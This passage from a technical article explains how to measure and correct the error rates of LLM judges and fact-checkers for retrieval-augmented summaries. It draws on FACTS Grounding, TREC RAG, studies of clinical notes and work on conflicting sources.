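1. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the answer is grounded. One ungrounded claim is enough to fail the whole answer.
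2. The same judges decide whether the answer addresses the request. If someone asks why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3" is grounded but fails this step.
3. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of answers that pass, and the model's final score is the average of the two.

These are some of the scores from the launch:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
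| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Developers have released several stronger models since.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later the best score on the same prompts was nine points lower, most likely because the judges and their instructions had changed. Both new judges are also among the top three models in the table. That may be because they are good at the task, but models also tend to favour their own output, which is why the benchmark uses more than one judge.

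### The GPT-5 judge against human raters

Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by comparing several candidates with human ratings of 320 answers. They published percentages instead of counts, but a split of 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers reproduces all their figures for GPT-5:

| Human rating | GPT-5 passed | GPT-5 flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 183 | 69 | 252 |
| Ungrounded | 22 | 46 | 68 |
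| Total | 205 | 115 | 320 |

GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers (68%) and wrongly flagged 69 of the 252 grounded ones (27%). Only 46 of its 115 flags (40%) were correct, so a reviewer who opened a flagged answer would usually find that it was grounded. GPT-5 classified 64% of the answers as grounded, compared with 79% for the human raters.

The same reconstruction works for the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It passed 77% of the answers, very close to the human figure, but caught only 33 of the 68 ungrounded ones. Its pass rate was close because its 35 misses and 42 false flags almost cancelled out. A checker can therefore estimate a system's error rate well even if it is bad at finding the individual errors.

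The two judges average 70% on this test, about eight points below the human figure. The published scores have margins of only two or three points, roughly what chance in the choice of prompts would produce, so those margins can't include the judges' own errors.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. The most accurate candidate was the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 81%, but it caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Labeling every answer grounded would have scored 79%. Cheng and colleagues instead used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. GPT-5 scored 80.1 on grounded answers and 50.3 on ungrounded ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 65.2.

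The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. With the prompt from the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5 caught only 19 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 18 grounded ones. With a slightly modified prompt, it caught 46 and wrongly flagged 69, and the share of the same answers that it judged to be grounded fell from 88% to 64%. Jacovi and colleagues had seen an even larger effect with GPT-4o, which passed between 18% and 98% of ungrounded answers across seven prompts. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

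### Correcting a rate for known errors

If a checker's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct its total. The formula uses four quantities:

- *p* is the true share of items that are unsupported.
- *q* is the share that the checker flags.
- *s* is the share of unsupported items that it catches.
- *f* is the share of supported items that it wrongly flags.

Flags on unsupported items make up *s* × *p* of all items, and flags on supported items make up *f* × (1 − *p*). Together they are all the flags:

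*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for LLM judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose the GPT-5 judge flags 40% of the answers from a new system. From the table, *s* is 46/68, or 0.676, and *f* is 69/252, or 0.274. The estimate is then:

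*p* = (0.40 − 0.274) / (0.676 − 0.274) ≈ 0.31

So about 31% of the new system's answers are probably ungrounded, not 40%.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. The formula divides by *s* − *f*, which is about 0.4 here, so an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes 2.5 points in *p*. *s* and *f* are also uncertain, because they were estimated from only 68 and 252 answers. Even if *q* were exact, the 95% range for *p* would run from about 19% to 44%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to calculate such ranges and narrow them by dividing the labelling between good and bad items.

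*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, whose *s* and *f* are close together. The correction can also give impossible results. If the GPT-5 judge flagged 25% of a system's answers, *q* would be smaller than *f*, and the formula would put the ungrounded share at minus 6%.

This happens in practice when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

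The formula also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for the new system as for the labelled answers. A law firm can't assume this if its rates come from FACTS Grounding, where the documents are mostly short and the requests need no expertise.

### When errors are rare

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are, as well as on the checker. Suppose a summariser produces 1,000 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, far higher than the leading checkers achieve on LLM-AggreFact. But it correctly flags 9 claims and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

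If a checker flags 90% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones, and 10 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it will flag 9 unsupported claims and about 49 supported ones. Only 9 of its roughly 58 flags will be right. On a test set in which half the claims are unsupported, 95% of the same checker's flags would be right. To get even half of its flags right on the 1,000 claims, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the supported ones.

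A checker's flags therefore become less reliable as the summariser improves, even if the checker stays the same. They can still save a lot of work, since a reviewer who reads only the 58 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 will find nine of the ten errors. But a reader who sees about five false alarms for every real error may stop checking the flags.

Rare errors are also hard to count with the correction formula. In this example, the checker flags nearly 6% of claims when only 1% are unsupported. The formula recovers the 1% if the team knows *f* is exactly 5%. If the team measures *f* as 4%, the estimate doubles to about 2%, and if the team measures it as 6%, the estimate is negative. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 supported claims. A team with that many labels could estimate the error rate directly from a random sample.

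### Checkers with the same score

Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on 14 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo had an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and MiniCheck had 77.4%. On five of the datasets, of the claims flagged by at least one checker, fewer than half were flagged by both. A team that uses only one of these checkers to study its summariser's mistakes would therefore see only some of them, and which ones it saw would depend on the checker.

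GPT-4 Turbo and the MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists. GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones. The MiniCheck model caught more of the unsupported claims but also wrongly flagged more of the supported ones. A hospital that worries most about missed errors would choose the MiniCheck model, but it couldn't tell that from balanced accuracy alone.

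Such differences affect conclusions about the systems being checked. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 for large ones, which would have biased a comparison against the small models.

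Godbole and Jia also tested whether checkers could identify which of two systems made fewer errors. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model misjudged 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels had none or by missing a real one. None of the checkers reversed a significant difference, so if a checker finds a clear gap between two systems, the direction is probably right even if the size is wrong.

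All five checkers in the study were also more likely to flag a supported claim if it shared few words with its source. A correct paraphrase such as "The patient no longer takes a blood thinner" is at risk of being flagged for this reason. A team that chooses its summariser by such a checker's score may end up with one that copies sentences instead of condensing them.

### Testing the correction on other systems

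Godbole and Jia tried the correction formula on the six language models in RAGTruth. They measured the MiniCheck model's error rates on one language model's output, used them to correct the estimates for the other five, and repeated this with each of the six. They also tried moving the checker's threshold, which is the score below which it flags a claim, until its total matched the human count for the first model. The table shows the average error in the estimated rate, in percentage points:

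| Type of text | No correction | Formula | Moved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four types of text. The algebra is correct, but the checker's error rates were estimated from too few examples or did not carry over to the other models. Results were worst when the rates were measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made the fewest errors of the six models. The average error for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries then rose from 4.5 points to 65.6, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made too few unsupported claims to estimate *s* well. Godbole and Jia advise against measuring the rates on the best system, although a team would naturally have most of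 its data from that system.

Moving the threshold improved the estimates for all four types. It makes false flags and misses cancel out, as they happened to do for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but doesn't make individual flags more trustworthy. It also requires a checker that gives a score, not just a label. When Godbole and Jia instead chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the estimates were worse than with no correction. A team that wants both to find errors and to count them may need two thresholds.

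### Errors in the human labels

All these measurements treat the human labels as correct. Seo and colleagues examined how far this holds for the 1,749 items in their collection that remained after they had discarded unverifiable statements. Four language models checked every item. The researchers then looked for items where at least one model disagreed with the human label and gave reasoning that three LLM judges accepted. They found 344 and examined each by hand, which took about four minutes per item:

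| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

So the model was clearly at fault in only a fifth of these disagreements. The researchers also found the items hard to judge. The two people who examined each item agreed only 52.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

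In 38% of the ambiguous items, the largest group, the source was incomplete or only hinted at the answer. Another 30% had wording with more than one reasonable meaning, such as "takes" in the apixaban summary. In 20%, the answer depended on background knowledge, such as that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In most of the rest, it depended on rounding.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the nine checkers the researchers compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and MiniCheck fell from second to fifth. The two best models agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

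The new ranking may be somewhat unfair to MiniCheck. The researchers could correct a label only if a language model had disputed it, so their changes may favour checkers that judge items similarly to those models. They left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but other general models may judge some items the same way. They also warn that the combined 16% of faulty items doesn't apply to the original datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the data first.

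Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the models, which may be the most useful finding for someone building a checker. The best model, o1, reached a macro-F1 of 88.7%. A team could also use labelled items from its own documents as examples, but would then need to leave them out of the test.

### Human assessors and LLM judges at TREC

The largest comparison of people and LLM judges on this task comes from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 RAG systems. For each sentence, GPT-4o and the assessors judged whether the first passage cited supported it fully, partially or not at all.

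GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentences. If each had picked labels at random in their usual proportions, they would have agreed about 34% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from GPT-4o's more lenient labels. It chose "no support" for only 18% of sentences, compared with 35% for the assessors.

Another person labelled 537 of the disagreements from scratch to check whether GPT-4o or the first assessor was right. This person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time in cases where the first assessors had worked without help. Thakur and colleagues report that assessors sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labelled a sentence as partially supported when it only shared a theme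 with the passage. The result suggests that human labels need checking too, but it depends on one person's judgment.

On a further 4,165 sentences, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before they chose their own, and agreement rose to 72%. These sentences were on different topics, which may explain some of the increase, but automation bias may also have contributed. The catalogue study above had the same weakness, because its labelling form showed the judge's verdict. A team that tests its checker this way will probably overestimate the checker's accuracy.

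GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much more closely on the systems' total scores than on individual labels. Thakur and colleagues ranked the systems by each set of scores and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was above 0.79, which means the rankings put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern as the previous year, with longer requests and a different judge, the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The judge ranked the systems much as the NIST assessors did, but its scores on individual topics varied more. Such a judge is therefore much safer for choosing between two summarisers than for deciding whether a doctor should trust one sentence.

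High raw agreement can be misleading when most items have the same label. A judge in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) matched human labels 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge's kappa was only 0.50, which implies about 73% agreement by chance alone. GPT-4o's 56% agreement at TREC corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. The difference between the two judges is real but much smaller in kappa than in raw agreement.

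### Validating a checker on local documents

Since neither scores nor error rates carry over reliably, a team needs labels for its own summaries. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Collect real output.** Use the summariser and the kinds of document that readers will meet, including long and messy ones. If the checker will compare several summarisers, include output from each.
2. **Freeze the checker.** Settle the model version, prompt and threshold before the test. Anyone who adjusts them after seeing the labels needs new labels for the final measurement.
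3. **Sample flagged and unflagged claims separately.** Choose at random within each group. Flagged claims alone can't reveal what the checker misses.
4. **Label without the verdict.** Two people who know the field should label each claim independently, with access to all the sources and not only the cited passage. They need an "ambiguous" option, and a third person should settle disagreements.
5. **Calculate *s*, *f* and the share of flags that are right**, each with a range. Look separately at doses, dates, negations, paraphrases, and claims that combine several passages, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them.
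6. **Repeat the test** when the summariser, the checker or the documents change.

The number of claims that need labels depends mostly on how many of them are unsupported. If a checker catches about 80% of unsupported claims, a sample containing 25 of them gives an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of 16 percentage points. The margin falls to 10 points with 60 unsupported claims and 5 points with 250. When only 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample would need about 1,200 claims to include 60 unsupported ones, so it helps to sample flagged claims more heavily.

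Here is an invented example. A checker flags 600 of 10,000 claims, and reviewers label 150 of the flagged claims and 450 of the others:

| Checker's verdict | Claims | Labelled | Unsupported among those labelled | Estimated unsupported in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,400 | 450 | 9 (2%) | 188 |

An estimated 428 claims, or 4.3%, are unsupported. The checker caught 240 of them, so *s* is 56%. It wrongly flagged 360 of the 9,572 supported claims, so *f* is just under 4%. This method needs no error rates from elsewhere, because the labels come from the claims the team wants to measure.

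These estimates are imprecise because they depend on only nine errors found among the unflagged claims. The true number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 65 to 310, and *s* could be anywhere from 44% to 78%. If the team needs a better estimate of missed errors, it should label more unflagged claims, even though nearly all of them will be correct.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

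A team that has a random sample of human labels can use prediction-powered inference to make its estimate more precise with the checker's verdicts on everything else. In its simplest form, the method takes the share of all claims that the checker flags and adds the human rate minus the checker's rate in the sample.

Suppose a checker flags 6% of 10,000 claims. In a random sample of 500, people find that 4% are unsupported, while the checker flags 7%. The checker's rate in the sample is three percentage points too high, so the estimate for the whole set is 6% − 3% = 3%. This is lower than the 4% in the sample because the sample has a higher share of flagged claims than the whole set, and so probably a higher share of unsupported ones too.

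That adjustment trusts the checker a lot. A later version, PPI++, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, adds a weight, λ, which it chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, while λ = 0 uses only the human labels. With λ = 0.4, the estimate in the example would be 4% − 0.4 × 1% = 3.6%. If the checker's verdicts are only weakly correlated with the human labels, the best λ is close to zero, and the automatic labels barely improve the estimate.

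The best-known use of this idea for RAG is ARES, which Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in 2024. ARES trains small judges on synthetic examples, runs them on many of a system's answers, and uses a few hundred human labels to correct the totals and give a range for them. It scores whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to those passages, and whether the answer addresses the question.

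A team can reuse *s* and *f* in the correction formula for another summariser, as long as the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on that summariser's output. Prediction-powered inference, however, needs labels from the summariser that the team is measuring. For example, the GPT-5 judge flagged 15 percentage points more answers than the human raters did. Subtracting those 15 points from the new system's 40% would give 25%, while the formula gave 31%. The subtraction is wrong here because the number of false flags depends on how many good answers there are, and the new system has fewer.

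Both methods correct only the overall rate, so a hospital can use them to estimate that about 4% of the claims in its summaries are unsupported, but not to identify which ones. They also can't correct for mistakes in the human labels. If 7% of the labels are wrong, as in the collection that Seo and colleagues examined, a measured error rate of 4% could consist largely of labelling mistakes. When errors are this rare, it is worth having a second expert recheck every claim that the first labelled "unsupported" and a sample of the rest.

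## Checking for omissions, distortions and claims about a whole collection

Suppose the system writes this about the patient on apixaban:

> Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started on 2 March for atrial fibrillation [A]. The dose fell to 2.5 mg on 9 March after nosebleeds [B].

Both sentences are correct, and their citations support them. Note C doesn't contradict either one, so even a checker that reads all three notes should pass the summary. But a doctor will conclude that the patient still takes 2.5 mg, because the summary omits that the treatment ended on 14 March.

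Support checks can't detect omissions because they only look for evidence of the claims a summary makes. A checker has to find omissions by identifying the important facts in the sources and looking for them in the summary.

### Why support scores reward saying less

Wu, Ko and colleagues, in *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, scored their own system with two measures that show the problem. One, the support score, is essentially citation recall. The other, in simplified form, is:

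coverage = required facts that the answer contains ÷ all required facts

Deleting an unsupported sentence raises the support score. It can't raise the coverage score, and lowers that score if the sentence contained a required fact. A system can therefore get 100% for support by writing a single supported sentence.

The TREC results for 2025 include an extreme case. NIST's assessors scored 20 runs (sets of answers from one system) for coverage, without help from a model in the scoring. Upadhyay and colleagues report these figures among others:

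| Run | Support | Coverage of vital facts |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Of the 20 runs, the one with the best support had the worst coverage, and the one with the best coverage had mediocre support. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because the assessors compared each sentence only with the first passage it cited. That penalises sentences that combine several sources, which a thorough answer needs. The two scores also come from different numbers of topics, 17 for support and 22 for coverage. The system in the last row did badly on both, so completeness alone does not explain poor support.

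### Listing the facts a summary must contain

TREC measures coverage with "nuggets". A nugget is a fact specific enough for an assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. The method dates from 2003, and Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe a version that uses GPT-4o:

1. Collect the documents that are relevant to the question.
2. List the facts that a good answer would contain, in at most 12 words each.
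3. Label a fact "vital" if an answer must include it to be good, and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
4. Compare each answer with the list, and decide whether it contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
5. Divide the number of vital facts that the answer fully contains by the number of vital facts on the list. Partial matches count as zero. A second score does the same for all the facts.

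For the apixaban record, a clinician might list three vital facts: the treatment stopped on 14 March, the reason was a gastrointestinal bleed, and the patient has atrial fibrillation. The last is vital because a patient with this condition who takes no anticoagulant may be at risk of a stroke. The starting dose and the cut after nosebleeds are "okay". Three summaries would then score as follows:

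| Summary | Claims supported | Vital facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started on 2 March for atrial fibrillation. The dose fell to 2.5 mg on 9 March after nosebleeds. | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Apixaban stopped on 14 March. | 100% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, started 2 March for atrial fibrillation, reduced after nosebleeds, stopped 14 March after a gastrointestinal bleed. | 100% | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

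Coverage, unlike support, separates the third summary from the others. However, the misleading first summary gets the same vital score as the second and a higher overall score, although the second is much safer to act on. An average treats vital facts as interchangeable. In high-stakes work, a few facts should be required, so that a summary fails if it omits a drug's current status, whatever else it contains.

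### Who should write the list

NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per topic to write a list from scratch and about an hour to edit a draft by GPT-4o. Pradeep and colleagues tested how much of this work a model could do, using 45 runs from 2024. When GPT-4o did everything, its ranking of the runs was close to the assessors', with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 for edited lists and 0.73 for lists written from scratch. On single topics the average tau was 0.36 to 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic method inadequate for debugging individual answers.

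Results on single topics improved when people edited the list and GPT-4o only matched answers against it. For the vital score, the average tau rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A team with enough human time for only one part of the work should use it to edit the list.

A hospital can't spend an hour on a list for every patient, but its summaries have to cover much the same questions each time. Clinicians can write those questions once: which drugs the patient takes now, what they are allergic to, which test results are outstanding, and who will see them next. A model then answers the questions twice, first from the full record and then from the summary alone, and a program compares the answers. If the question is whether the patient takes a blood thinner, the model should answer "no" from the record and will probably answer "yes, 2.5 mg" from the misleading summary. This test also catches summaries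 whose sentences are all correct but suggest something false when read together.

The first set of answers has to come from the whole record, not just the passages that the search step found for the summary.

### Coverage scores have their own bias

Long answers tend to score higher on coverage, and short ones on support. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, measured the rank correlation between answer length and coverage on each topic. It averaged 0.42 on one set of topics and 0.72 on another, where a model had written the list of facts. Better systems may also write longer answers, so length alone may not explain the higher coverage.

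People don't necessarily prefer the answer with more facts. NIST's assessors compared two of the team's runs side by side and, on 13 of 17 topics, favoured the run that covered fewer vital facts. On a second set of topics the preference went the other way, though that difference could be due to chance. Limiting length and reporting support and coverage separately prevents the easiest ways of inflating either score. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) combines the two in one measure, which counts a fact only if the answer cites a document that contains it.

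Omissions are common even with current models. On 25 topics for which assessors wrote the lists of facts, the best run in 2026 fully covered 73% of the vital facts and the median run covered 49%. Two topics had no vital facts and counted as zero, so the highest possible score was 92%. The answers could be up to 1,024 words and drew on a collection of about 563 million web documents, so a summary of one patient's notes should do better.

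Coverage checks also catch failures that a support check would miss. In one of Zendel and colleagues' runs, the model received an instruction during a review step to add a citation to the first sentence of a 922-word report. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the finished report.

### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

Few medical studies count omissions and invented content in the same documents. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues did so in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), using notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps, and produced 450 notes.

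Fifty doctors took part in the review. Two of them checked every sentence of each note for evidence in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant content missing from the note. They called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
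| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

There were nine times as many omissions as inventions. The ratio between the two percentages is only a little over two because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention is more likely to be serious than an omission, since 44% of inventions were major compared with 17% of omissions. But the notes still contained more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions. A perfect claim checker would have caught only the 84 major inventions, or 23% of the 370 major errors.

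The omission count may be somewhat high, because a fact that came up in two sentences of the conversation could count twice. The totals also include experiments that went badly. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes produced this way had 47 major omissions, compared with 24 for a structured prompt without the extraction step.

Over four experiments with notes in a fixed format, the team added rules to its prompts, such as including all important negative findings and giving every medicine's dose, frequency and purpose. Major omissions fell from 61 to none, while invented statements barely changed, from four to three. This is encouraging, but the result needs a test on new consultations, because the team refined its prompts on the same kind of small sample it used to evaluate them, and because it works for Tortus AI, a company that sells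 such software.

Physicians who reviewed the AI-drafted discharge notes in the *JAMA Network Open* study also reported missing information far more often than made-up content. A team that checks only for unsupported claims will miss omissions, which are probably more common.

### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also report a finding but leave out the conditions under which it holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

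- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the sample, 20% already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries that did, for a simple request and for one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
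|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, and they tried only one wording of the request. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped. At zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

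They also compared the models' summaries of full articles with expert summaries written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The difference in frequency was smaller, because odds exaggerate differences between common events. For example, ChatGPT-4o's 65% is about three times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds are more than seven times as high.

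Many of these changes are mild, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with", which many readers would not object to. The change most likely to affect a patient, from a finding to a recommendation, appeared in only 0.5% to 5% of summaries by the four older models. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates are out of date.

Some of the examples are serious, however. LLaMA 3.3 summarised a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people by calling it "an effective and safe treatment option". The trial's conclusion was much narrower:

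| | Trial's conclusion | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not given |
| Comparison | Placebo | Not given |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Not given |
| Effect on body mass index | None | Not given |
| Safety | Not given | "Safe" |

Under a strict definition of support, the summary fails because a reader can accept that a drug beat a placebo for 26 weeks without accepting that it is safe. In practice, a checker may pass the sentence because the drug, the disease and the direction of the effect all match. Having an LLM judge fill in a table like this one and compare the rows is more reliable. Every summary drops some details, so a missing duration may be acceptable, but the judge should always flag a property that appears only in the summary. It should also flag the loss of any limit on which patients, cases or years the finding applies to.

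### When sources disagree

Faced with two sources that give different figures, a model often picks one and writes it as fact. Each claim then has a source that supports it, and the reader never learns of the disagreement. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, presents a summariser called CAMS that looks for such conflicts before it writes:

1. It splits each document into claims and stores the exact quotation behind each one.
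2. It groups claims that have similar meanings. An entailment model must confirm that each claim follows from the other, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" look almost identical to a program that compares meanings. Without this confirmation, the precision of the grouping fell from 90% to 71%.
3. It takes pairs of claims that are similar but not equivalent, or that share a name or number, and tests whether they contradict each other.
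4. It includes both sides of a conflict in the summary and cites a source for each.

Guan tested CAMS on 245 news stories with known disagreements. A disagreement counted as reported only if the summary gave both versions and attributed each to a document that contained it. CAMS reported 61% of the disagreements, compared with 18% for a language model that wrote a summary with citations and 22% for a method that selects quotations first. CAMS cost about eight times as much as a single call to the model.

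Giving both versions is right for two newspapers that disagree about a death toll. It would be wrong for the apixaban record. "Note A gives the dose as 5 mg twice daily, while Note C states that the drug was stopped" describes a disagreement that doesn't exist, because both notes were correct on the day someone wrote them. Before a checker can decide what the summary should contain, it has to work out how the earlier source A relates to the later source C:

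| Relation | Example | What the summary should contain |
|---|---|---|
| A and C disagree about the same moment | Two witnesses give different speeds for a car | Both versions, each with its source |
| C replaces A | A parliament amends a law | C as the current position, and A only as dated history |
| C corrects A | A laboratory withdraws a test result | C, with A mentioned only as an error |
| C copies A | A letter of 20 March reproduces a drug list from 2 March | The information with its original date |
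| C doesn't cover the subject | An eye clinic's note omits the patient's heart drugs | A, if nothing else has changed it |

The fourth row shows why "the latest document wins" is a dangerous rule. The letter of 20 March may still list apixaban 5 mg twice daily, and the rule would let it override Note C because the letter is newer, even though its information is older. The system needs to store the dates of both the document and the information, and most systems do not. *NuggetIndex* (2026) lists ordinary passage retrieval as having no temporal features.

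If the dates don't show which version is right, the summary should give both with their dates, and a person should decide between them. A doctor who reads "stopped 14 March [C], but listed as current in a letter of 20 March [D]" can phone the pharmacy to check.

To enforce the rule on replaced information, a checker can list every drug, diagnosis, law or decision in the summary whose status can change, and search the whole record for later events affecting each one. It then requires the summary to include the most recent change. The misleading apixaban summary fails this test, even though neither of its sentences is about the present, because the last change it reports is from 9 March and the record contains one from 14 March.

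### Claims that no single passage supports

"Most respondents opposed the plan" is a claim about a whole collection, so a handful of responses can't support it. A checker that searches for supporting passages will find responses opposing the plan, and may pass the claim even if they were a small minority. If a document already contains the total, such as an official report on the consultation, the summary can cite it, provided it makes clear whose count it is.

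Counting the citations attached to a claim doesn't reliably show how many documents support it. For facts that at least two documents supported, Guan found that CAMS identified 64% of the supporting sources and the quotation-first method identified 38%, so a total based on those citations would be far too low.

The claim splitter should send claims about a whole collection to a separate check. Ordinary software can find many of them by searching for words such as "most", "few", "several", "all", "none", "only", "typically" or "consensus". Claims without such a word are harder to find. For example, "Residents opposed the plan", the kind of unquantified generalisation that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, could refer to three people or three thousand. An LLM judge has to identify these claims by assessing whether one document could establish them.

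To check a claim about a number or a majority, the system needs a record of how it counted:

1. **Define the collection.** Decide which documents belong to it, and whether 300 copies of a campaign letter count as 300 responses or one.
2. **Define the labels.** For a consultation, these might be "opposes", "supports", "mixed", "unclear" and "does not discuss the plan". Write down how to treat borderline cases, such as someone who would accept the plan with changes.
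3. **Label every document separately.** A model reads one response at a time and returns a label with the quotation that justifies it. Software confirms that the quotation is in the response.
4. **Count with ordinary software.** A language model that reads all the responses at once and estimates the balance leaves nothing to audit.
5. **Audit a random sample from each label.** People who can't see the model's labels assign their own.
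6. **Correct the total and compare it with the wording.** "Most" needs more than half, and the summary must make clear what it is half of.

Suppose a consultation receives 2,000 responses, and the model labels 1,100 of them (55%) as opposed. "Most respondents opposed the plan" looks safe. Reviewers then check 200 responses from each group:

| Model's label | Responses | Checked | Opposed, according to reviewers | Estimated total opposed |
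|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 1,100 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 990 |
| Anything else | 900 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 45 |

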